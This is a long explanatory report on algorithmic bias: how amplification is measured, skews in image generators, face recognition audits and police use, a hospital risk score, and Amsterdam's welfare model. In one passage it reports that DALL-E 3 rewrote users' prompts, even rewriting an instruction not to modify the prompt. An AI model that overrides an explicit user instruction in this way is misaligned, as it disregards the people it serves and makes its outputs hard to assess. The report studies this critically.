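Finding the best labels for thousands of pictures under hundreds of such rules is too hard to do directly. The researchers used a technique called Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each rule with an adjustable penalty:

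1. The model labels each picture separately, as usual.
2. The algorithm counts the men and women predicted for each activity. If the ratio is outside the permitted range, it raises the penalty on the excessive combination, such as "cooking" with "woman".
3. The model labels the pictures again with the penalties subtracted from its scores. Labels change first in the pictures where it only slightly preferred "woman".
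4. The algorithm repeats these steps until every ratio is within range, or for at most 100 rounds.

The method doesn't need correct labels for the new pictures, but it assumes that they have the same gender ratios as the training images. On the test images it had these effects:

| | Activities | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification before | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Mean amplification after | 0.025 | 0.021 |
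| Ratios outside the margin before | 149 | 38 |
| Ratios outside the margin after | 102 | 16 |
| Recognition performance before | 24.14% | 45.40% |
| Recognition performance after | 24.01% | 45.38% |

The correction barely reduced accuracy but removed only about half of the amplification. In the cooking example, the predicted share of women fell from 84% to 80%, still well above the permitted maximum of 72%.

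A much simpler change worked better on the object task. Wang and Russakovsky (2021, *Directional Bias Amplification*) reanalysed the published predictions and found that the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. They moved the cut-off for predicting "man" until the two shares matched. Mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, so much of the measured amplification came from a general tendency to predict men.

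### Which way the bias runs

Wang and Russakovsky also identified three faults in the original metric. The most important is that it cannot distinguish a model that mispredicts objects because of gender from one that mispredicts gender because of objects. In the training images, 70% of the people pictured with keyboards were men, compared with 83% in the model's predictions. The error came from the gender labels, because the model labeled 78% of the people in pictures that actually contained keyboards as men. It detected keyboards in men's pictures less often than they appeared there, so the increase did not come from predicting too many keyboards for men.

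The original metric also does not account for how common each group is. The collection contains about 2.5 times as many men as women, but men appear in only 56% of the oven pictures, which is less than one would expect by chance. Ovens are therefore linked to women, but the metric counts them as linked to men because men appear in more than half of the oven pictures. When the model exaggerated the link to women by predicting even fewer men with ovens, the metric recorded a reduction in bias.

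The remaining fault is that the metric only tracks groups that are positively linked to a label, so equal errors can get very different scores. Suppose 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men in a test set are painting, and two models each make ten mistakes that strengthen the stereotype of painters as women. The first model misses all 10 men who paint and scores 0.2, because women's share of the predicted painters rises from 80% to 100%. The second wrongly labels the 10 other women as painters and scores only 0.033, because women's share rises to 83%.

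The directional metric calculates two differences for every pair of group and task:

- Group to task: P(task predicted | group) − P(task present | group)
- Task to group: P(group predicted | task) − P(group present | task)

It averages each kind separately. When a group and a task occur together less often than expected by chance, it reverses the sign, so a positive result always means a stronger link. In the painting example, both models now get the same group-to-task score because each is wrong about 10 people in a group of 50.

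The researchers tested the new directional metric by covering up the people in photographs, which should stop a model from using their appearance to predict objects. The original metric nearly doubled, from 0.010 to 0.019, which would suggest that hiding people made the model more biased. The directional metric showed that group-to-task amplification fell from 0.001 to −0.005, while task-to-group amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model could guess gender only from the surroundings. The researchers suggest that developers can often eliminate task-to-group amplification by not predicting gender, for instance by writing "person" in an image caption.

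### What makes amplification stronger

The causes of amplification are hard to isolate in real photographs, because gender is connected with clothing, setting and much else. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using artificial groups. The researchers took standard collections of small images of things such as clothes and animals, and randomly divided the categories into "positive" and "negative" classes for a model to learn. They created two groups by inverting some of the images, as in a photographic negative. Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows, so the researchers could set the strength of the bias. At one setting, they inverted 20% of the images in the positive class and 80% of those in the negative class. A model could get 80% of its answers right using only whether an image was inverted.

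The models, which all used a standard image-recognition design, did not amplify bias when the groups were evenly spread, because there was no link to exaggerate. Amplification generally grew with the bias in the data until that bias neared its maximum, which left little room for exaggeration.

Small models amplified bias heavily, probably because they could learn only the easiest signal, which was whether an image was inverted. Amplification fell as models grew, then rose again in the largest ones. The researchers suggest that large models can learn both the content and the group, and use the group to make their predictions more confident. Among large models, overconfidence was associated with more amplification, but the overall relationship was weak.

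More training data always improved accuracy, but it reduced amplification only beyond a certain amount. Models trained on very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they had not learned the bias. Amplification also changed greatly during training. It was strongest at the start, when the models had learned to tell whether an image was inverted but not what it showed, then declined as accuracy improved and rose slightly at the end. A developer who stops training early to save money may therefore release a more biased model.

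When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model detected inversion and the pictured object defined the group, early training weakened the bias. They also blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied which was more visible. The model amplified the bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. This fits the cooking example, where a person's apparent gender may be clearer than what they are doing.

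Accuracy is a useful but imperfect guide to amplification. The setting that limits how closely a model fits its training data worked best at 0.00019 for accuracy and at 0.00052 for minimizing amplification, so a developer tuning only for accuracy would have chosen a more biased model. The study covers only two classes and two artificial groups, and its exact values may not apply to photographs of people.

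Compressing a finished model can also amplify bias without lowering average accuracy. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, removed most of the weights from models that labelled celebrity photographs with 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "big nose". Removing 90% to 95% of the weights did not substantially increase bias. Removing more increased amplification for some groups, even though average accuracy remained slightly above the full model's. Training a separate model for each attribute had a larger effect than compression. For "big nose", amplification by gender was 0.11 in a separate model and 0.03 in one that learned all 40 attributes together.

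### Zero amplification can still be unfair

A model that does not amplify the skew in its training data still reproduces it. If the invented bank's lending staff previously approved 80% of group A and 70% of group B, a model that approves the same shares has zero amplification but preserves the ten-point gap. Hall and colleagues make the same point about any data in which an advantaged group receives the preferred outcome more often.

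Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS scores at nearly every cut-off, despite the racial gap in false positive rates. They recommend the metric for tasks with reliable labels that a model ought to match, such as whether a photograph contains a keyboard, but arrest records don't meet that condition.

### Counting people who do not exist

An image generator produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. There is no correct gender or skin tone for a picture of "a doctor", so an assessor cannot calculate error rates. Instead, the assessor generates many images from prompts that don't mention either and counts how often each gender and skin tone appears.

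Researchers usually use software to count the men and women in generated images. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used a face-analysis program called DeepFace to label 8,000 images as showing men or women. One of the researchers checked 50 images by eye and agreed with the program on 48. Such labels record how a generated face looks to a program or a reviewer, and having only two labels leaves out androgynous and non-binary people.

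Skin tone is harder to measure, because generators often add warm lighting that changes the colours. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) first used the background to correct each image's colour balance. Software then located the face, excluded the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, identified the dominant colours in the remaining skin, and matched these to the nearest shade on established scales, such as the ten-point Monk scale. The method still measures make-up along with skin, so blush on women's cheeks moved some results towards darker shades.

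### Three baselines, three verdicts

Whether a generator amplifies bias depends on what the assessor compares its images with. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar showed how much the choice matters in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). They studied Stable Diffusion, an early generator whose training images and captions were public. For each of 62 occupations, they compared the percentage of women in the generated images, G, with the percentage in a sample of training images whose captions named the occupation, T:

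amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

In the engineer example, women appeared in 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. But the training captions often mentioned gender, while the prompts did not. Women were 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions mentioned gender and 10% in the rest. When the researchers counted only training images whose captions resembled a prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", the amplification disappeared.

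The reason is that people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions specified gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. A model trained on such captions learns that "female mechanic" means a woman and that plain "mechanic" usually means a man. The researchers also found that "president" in training captions could refer to the head of a company or club, whereas the generator mostly drew heads of state.

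Across all occupations in which the training and generated images leaned the same way, the average amplification shrank as the comparison became closer:

| Comparison | Average amplification in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
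| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is a lower bound, because many of the reused captions stated the person's gender and the generator nearly always followed them. Without those captions, the figure was 2.05 points. The results suggest that the model mostly reproduced a pattern in its captions. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets an image of a woman only 10% of the time, but rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use could help.

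Comparing a model's images with labour statistics, rather than with its training data, measures how far the data and the model together depart from reality. Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion with US figures for 20 occupations. Women hold about half of the jobs in the average occupation on their list, but 76.4% of the generated images showed men. The shortfall of women averaged 27 percentage points in the first model, 28 in the second, 31 in the third (SDXL) and 20 in the fourth (SD 3 Medium), so newer models were not consistently closer to reality. One of the largest gaps was for social workers: 82% are women, but only 22% were in the second model's images. The models showed a majority of men even in the ten occupations associated with women, so they did not simply exaggerate the workforce's existing divisions.

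Official job categories don't always match the wording of a prompt. Women are about 29% of US janitors and 89% of housekeeping cleaners, so the right figure for "a cleaner" depends on which job people take the word to mean.

A third possible baseline is an equal split, and the three can lead to different conclusions about the same images. Women are 9% of US pilots but made up 12% to 20% of the pilots the three older models drew. These models overrepresented women relative to the workforce but fell far short of an equal split. Wang and Russakovsky found a similar reversal in a text model that filled in pronouns for occupations. Its output showed strong amplification when compared with an equal split, but the opposite when compared with US labour statistics.

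### Gemini and the problem of overcorrection

Developers have tried to correct image generators by changing the steps between the user's request and the image. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazis as Black men. After a severe backlash, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people, according to Hammad and Sowah's *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Varying ethnicity doesn't make pictures of a doctor inaccurate, but it usually does for pictures of a German soldier in 1943.

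Hammad and Sowah could not test Gemini during the suspension, but they found a milder form of the problem in OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They generated 50 images for each of 30 professions with four models. DALL-E 3 showed more women than men in 28 of the professions. Women made up 78% of its CEOs and 73% of its pilots. Two Stable Diffusion models showed only male CEOs.

The cause was visible in DALL-E 3's responses, which included a rewritten version of each prompt. The system once expanded "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. When the researchers added an instruction not to modify the prompt, it rewrote that instruction too. An earlier study of DALL-E 3 had found that women made up 29.7% of the medical professionals it depicted, compared with 82% of the doctors and surgeons in this study. The prompts differed, but Hammad and Sowah suspect that OpenAI changed the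 system between the two studies. A hidden rewriting step can therefore make an assessment out of date even if the underlying model stays the same.

Asking for variety is also an unreliable way to reach a chosen proportion. *DebiasPI* (2025) reports that DALL-E 3 still produced 71% men when given a list of genders to choose from. The researchers then kept a running count of its choices, and once a group reached its target, the system stopped choosing it for the rest of the batch. Like the corpus-level constraints of 2017, this works because it controls a ratio across many outputs. It would not have prevented Gemini's mistake, because counting outputs does not show whether a prompt leaves the person's identity open.

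### Generators in 2025 and 2026

Newer generators are less skewed on some tests. *BiasIG* (2026), a comparison of eight image models, found that recent ones were fairer to begin with, while three debiasing methods applied to an older model helped little. In a small test of five occupations by Gupta and Brown, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew men in 68.5% of images, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. However, the test used only 20 images per occupation, and every construction worker was still a man.

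Image models still reproduce familiar stereotypes. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested 12 occupations with gender-neutral prompts and found mostly men among CEOs, developers and presidents, and mostly women among nurses and librarians. Only teachers were near gender parity, and light skin dominated in most occupations. With ten images per occupation from each model, the test can detect only large skews.

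Two current generators can also have opposite defaults. In January 2026, Balestrio tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that specified nothing about the person, generating 400 images per prompt from each model:

| Share of women | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
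| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Pooling both models gives 61.5% women, a moderate figure that describes neither of them. GPT Image 1.5 went from almost no women to a large majority when the prompt changed from "a human being" to "someone", so an assessor who tested only one wording could have concluded either that the model underrepresents women or that it overrepresents them. The software classified about 96% of the people drawn by both generators as white. Two years after Google's overcorrection, Gemini produced no one classified as Black in 1,600 images from these prompts.

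The number of people in the picture matters as well. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, took 25 prompts from university course materials and generated 250 images with each of two newer models. Adding up their counts gives these shares of men:

| | GPT Image 2 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People shown alone | 93% (125 of 134) | 76% (87 of 114) |
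| People shown in groups | 52% (240 of 460) | 64% (507 of 788) |

About 74% of US computer science undergraduates are men. Relative to that share, GPT Image 2 exaggerated the skew when it drew one person and reduced it when it drew several. The mechanism from the cooking example may explain this. When the model draws a single figure, it has to make one choice, and the most typical programmer is a man, whereas a group can include more than one kind of person. The single portraits were also skewed toward light skin, which appeared in 84% of GPT Image 2's and 95% of Imagen 4's.

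The images a model produces for a particular request can be more uniform than the averages suggest. For prompts about using AI, GPT Image 2 drew ten images of a person alone, all of them men, and Imagen 4 drew ten, all of them women. An instructor making one slide would not notice either pattern.

### When outputs become training data

The measurements so far describe a model at one moment. Bias can also grow over time if a model's decisions affect the data used to train or update it. Predictive policing is a standard example. The software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols create some of those records.

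Imagine two districts with the same amount of crime. Past patrols were heavier in district A, so it has 60 recorded crimes and district B has 40. The police have ten patrols, and each records ten crimes a month wherever it goes. The table shows district A's share of all recorded crime under three ways of using the software:

| Rule for sending the ten patrols | Start | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 5 months |
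|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded crime | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Eight to the district with more records | 60% | 70% | 73% | 77% |
| All ten to the district with more records | 60% | 80% | 87% | 93% |

Under the first rule, the software doesn't amplify the original error, but the error never goes away. District A gets six patrols, which record 60 crimes, and district B gets four, which record 40, so each month's data appear to confirm the prediction. Under the other rules, the police turn a moderate difference into a lopsided decision, as the image model did with ambiguous cooks. Unlike the image model's decisions, the police's decisions then affect the data used as evidence for later predictions.

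More data of the same kind would not help, but the police could adjust for where they patrolled. Under the second rule, eight patrols record 80 crimes in district A and two record 20 in district B. Dividing by the number of patrols gives ten crimes per patrol in both districts, which correctly suggests that the districts are equal. This adjustment is impossible under the third rule, because nobody patrols district B.

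A similar loop can develop when generated images end up in the training data of later generators. Suppose women are 30% of the engineers in the original photographs, and each new generator lowers their share by 4.35 percentage points, the average amplification Seshadri and colleagues measured relative to training images with similar captions and no gender words. If each generator is trained only on the previous one's images, the fifth will show about 8% women. If original photographs always make up half of the training data, the share will instead settle at about 21%. Real models would not lower the share by a constant amount, but the calculation shows why keeping original photographs in the training data limits the decline.

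Small groups can disappear even if the model is unbiased on average. A group that makes up 1% of a generator's output has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 images. If it is absent, a new model trained only on that sample would have no examples of the group to learn from.

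## Face analysis and hospital risk scores: systems changed after outside audits

Programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman give answers that are right or wrong, unlike image generators, so an assessor can count their mistakes for each group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products and found that they misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies soon released better versions. In 2019, another outside audit found that a risk score widely used in US healthcare underestimated the needs of Black patients, and the score's developer then helped test a fix. The two faults had different causes, and better data of the same kind would have fixed the face analysis products but not the risk score.

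### A test set of politicians

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two photo collections that researchers used to test face-analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the first collection, so a program could misclassify all of them and still be 95.6% accurate on that collection.

The researchers built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women held a large share of the seats and skin colour differs widely between the African and Nordic countries. They grouped people by skin type instead of race because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many skin tones. A dermatologist assigned every face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors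 use to assess skin cancer risk. The researchers then merged the three lighter types and the three darker ones, so that a label wrong by one step would usually leave a person in the same group.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++:

| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
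| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

*Gender Shades* defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but its numbers are consistent only if they are the share of each group that the software misclassified. Random guessing would misclassify about half of any group, so for darker-skinned women the two weaker products had error rates closer to chance than to zero. Checking sex and skin type separately would have understated the problem, because IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, both well below its rate for darker-skinned women.

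Differences between the photographs might have explained the gap, because almost all the darker-skinned people were African, most of the lighter-skinned people were European, and the European portraits tended to be sharper. The researchers therefore looked at South Africa alone, where 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned politicians had portraits with similar lighting and poses. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, about 37 of 154, and nobody else. Since it made no mistakes on about 192 darker-skinned men, dark skin alone can't account for the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender that are common among darker-skinned women.

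### The re-test, and what it can prove

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the portraits from the original audit through the products on sale in 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered. According to a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, the three companies from the original audit had released new versions with significantly lower error rates for women and darker-skinned people. Amazon and Kairos did much worse, with error rates of up to 31% for darker-skinned women.

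The commentary cautions that the study doesn't prove public naming caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. Suppose a named company cut its error rate from 35% to 15%, and an unnamed company stood at 31% in 2018. If the unnamed company had been at 33% a year earlier, the industry was hardly improving by itself, and naming is a plausible cause of the named company's progress. If it had been at 45%, it had improved by 14 points without being named. The named companies were not a random sample either. Buolamwini and Gebru picked Microsoft and IBM partly because both invested heavily in AI, and such companies may have been improving faster anyway.

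Microsoft's own account is better evidence of a causal link. After the audit, the company described in a blog post how it had changed its training data and testing so that the software would perform comparably across skin tones and genders.

The re-test also can't rule out that companies improved mainly on this test. Buolamwini and Gebru had made the portraits available for download, so a developer could have trained a model on the same faces that Raji and Buolamwini later used. A developer could also have moved the cut-off between "man" and "woman". Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men, so a cut-off that favoured "woman" would have lowered the women's error rate and raised the men's without improving the software's ability to read faces. Separating these explanations from general progress would require new photographs of other people, including darker-skinned people from outside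 Africa and pictures from ordinary settings. Official portraits are an easy test, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates elsewhere.

Deborah Raji told The Markup, in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, that *Gender Shades* named the companies to start a public conversation. She considered it "a bit sad that we rely so much on public outcry", because the method suits face analysis, where anyone can see a misclassified face, better than an interest-rate formula, which few people will get angry about. Companies that commission their own audits usually keep the results behind nondisclosure agreements, and other companies avoid audits. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, said that potential clients' lawyers feared an audit would reveal a problem the company could not fix, because the company could then no longer deny knowing about it.

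### From guessing gender to matching identities

The three products classified faces by gender, whereas face recognition software estimates whether two photographs show the same person. Its most dangerous error is a false match, which treats two strangers as one person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested many companies' algorithms for this error. In its 2019 results, false match rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. The association, a trade body, stresses that the rates were still low. When NIST tested 116 algorithms on US police mugshots, only four falsely matched more than 1% of pairs in any racial or sex group.

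Even a low false match rate can produce many errors when the software searches a large database. If two strangers' photographs falsely match once in a million comparisons, searching 19 million photographs will return 19 wrong people on average. The size of the disparity between groups also depends on the software version. In NIST's tests, software from the supplier Cognitec made the most errors on West African women aged 65 and over, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes a clear improvement for this group between the company's 2018 and 2024 algorithms.

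### Police searches in the UK

British police were still using an older version of Cognitec's software in 2025. *Summary* (2025), from the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, reports that forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, typically with a face from CCTV or a phone. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to test the software, which it did on a Metropolitan Police dataset. When the right person was among the stored photographs, the algorithm found them in over 99% of searches.

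The disparity appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the false positive identification rate, the share of these searches that wrongly return a match, was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a rate of 9.9% for Black women at a match threshold of 0.8.

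Police could shrink the gap by requiring a closer match, and briefly did. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the match threshold enough to significantly reduce it. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%, according to documents quoted in Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access*. Those percentages include both correct and incorrect matches, so we can't tell from them how many useful leads the police lost.

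A 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, had shown a similar pattern. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that a significant racial imbalance in false positives emerged as the threshold fell to 0.58 and 0.56. Some forces use 0.6. An assessment is therefore valid only if it tests the setting that the police use. Field results cannot replace such a test because they contain too few errors to compare groups. POST counts ten false alerts among the 2,077 that the Metropolitan Police's system produced in 2024–25.

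Few outsiders could press for a correction while the database results were private. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after the police chiefs did.

The Home Office argued that people would catch the software's mistakes, since trained staff must compare the faces themselves and investigators must look for other evidence. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found this safeguard unreliable, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on matches without enough further checks. The inspectors also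 found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

POST links facial recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

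The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement algorithm with no significant demographic variation at suitable settings. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), forces can adopt it only from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the problem.

Essex Police reacted faster to a different disparity, pausing its live facial recognition cameras after a study found that they were significantly more likely to identify Black people, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* describes a further test, in which the correct identification rate was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men. The differences between groups were not statistically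 significant, so chance could explain a gap of this size, though a larger test might still confirm it. By March 2026 the force had revised its policies and updated the software, and was preparing to resume using the cameras, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026).

### A hospital score that predicted cost

US health systems run programmes that give some patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, many systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its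 programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, care in the following year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An assessor who checked calibration against cost would have passed the algorithm.

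The same scores understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. A count of diagnoses could miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores.

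This happened because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that people can still be kept from care by poverty (for instance, through poor transport or inflexible jobs), distrust of doctors, or discrimination by them. For example, suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get to appointments and costs $10,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will give the second patient a lower score, and that patient would have to become sicker to get the same score as the first.

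The researchers simulated the effect on admissions to the programme by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not be expected to match this result, because the simulation used patients' recorded health in the year that the score was meant to predict.

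### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. None used race. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
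| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Having the model predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it flagged. This change also made the model better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so whether accuracy fell depends on the programme's purpose.

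Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random from each score level. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After finishing the analysis, the team contacted the developer, which their article does not name. The developer repeated the test on its own records of 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two sides then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the existing method and inputs. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

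The 84% figure comes from an experiment on past records. The article describes a wider rollout only as a goal for a future version, so the figure is evidence that the repair can work, but it does not measure any change in patients' care.

### Why the two repairs differ

A developer can improve a gender classifier by adding photographs of the people it gets wrong, because the classifier is trained to predict the right thing but has too few examples. Adding more insurance claims to the hospital model would have made it better at predicting cost, but not at recognising illness in people on whom the health system spends less. The COMPAS dispute involved a similar weakness, since both sides judged the scores against arrests rather than crimes committed. Assessors can detect that a model was trained to predict the wrong outcome only by comparing its predictions with a different measure.

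The access an audit requires affects who can carry it out. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only public photographs and products that anyone could try. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the scores, the inputs, the prediction target and patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely get. The developer in their case cooperated without being named, although the researchers warn that their experience may not be typical.

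A new prediction target can also be flawed. Medical records include chronic conditions only if a doctor has diagnosed them, so a model that predicts these conditions may still underestimate the health needs of people with poor access to care, though by less than a model that predicts spending.

### When the purpose itself is in dispute

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen a system's objective may certify an unequal policy. They call this risk "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice into a technical target, and the system then passes a set of metrics and reaches the public with an auditor's approval. Their main example is the hospital score, because it predicted its target well but the target was the wrong one.

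The same example supports a reply, because an audit exposed the bad target. Ragnedda and Ruiu themselves consider audits necessary, and they want auditors also to ask who defined the problem and which alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Obermeyer and colleagues in effect answered part of the first question, but did not ask whether a health system should reserve extra help for so few patients.

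Accuracy tests of face recognition software can miss disparities in whom police choose to scan. South Wales officers used a phone app to scan 257 adults and 14 children in 2025. People from ethnic minorities were 24% of those the officers selected, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Even perfectly accurate software would not change those figures, because officers decide whom to scan.

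Parliament can decide whether police should scan faces at all, which auditors have no special authority to settle. It can also address unequal error rates, which still put innocent people at risk while the practice continues. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. The government's narrower plans of November 2026 would require independent bias testing of police technology and limit face recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. Under these plans, a new watchdog could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules.

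## Amsterdam's welfare check: bias corrected in training, reversed in use

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model for bias before using it on welfare applications, whereas outsiders found the faults in the face analysis products and the hospital score after both were in use. The city found that the model wrongly flagged too many migrants, retrained it and got good results in a second test. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was biased in the opposite direction, and the city ended the project.

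### A model trained on past investigations

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits broke. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to profile parents for fraud, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them, mostly migrants or migrants' children (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

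Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems with a larger share of those it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

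Caseworkers normally read each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators. Smart Check was meant to take over this first selection. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the model used 15 features, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the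 decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Officials had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

### Sharing out the wrong investigations

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
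|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
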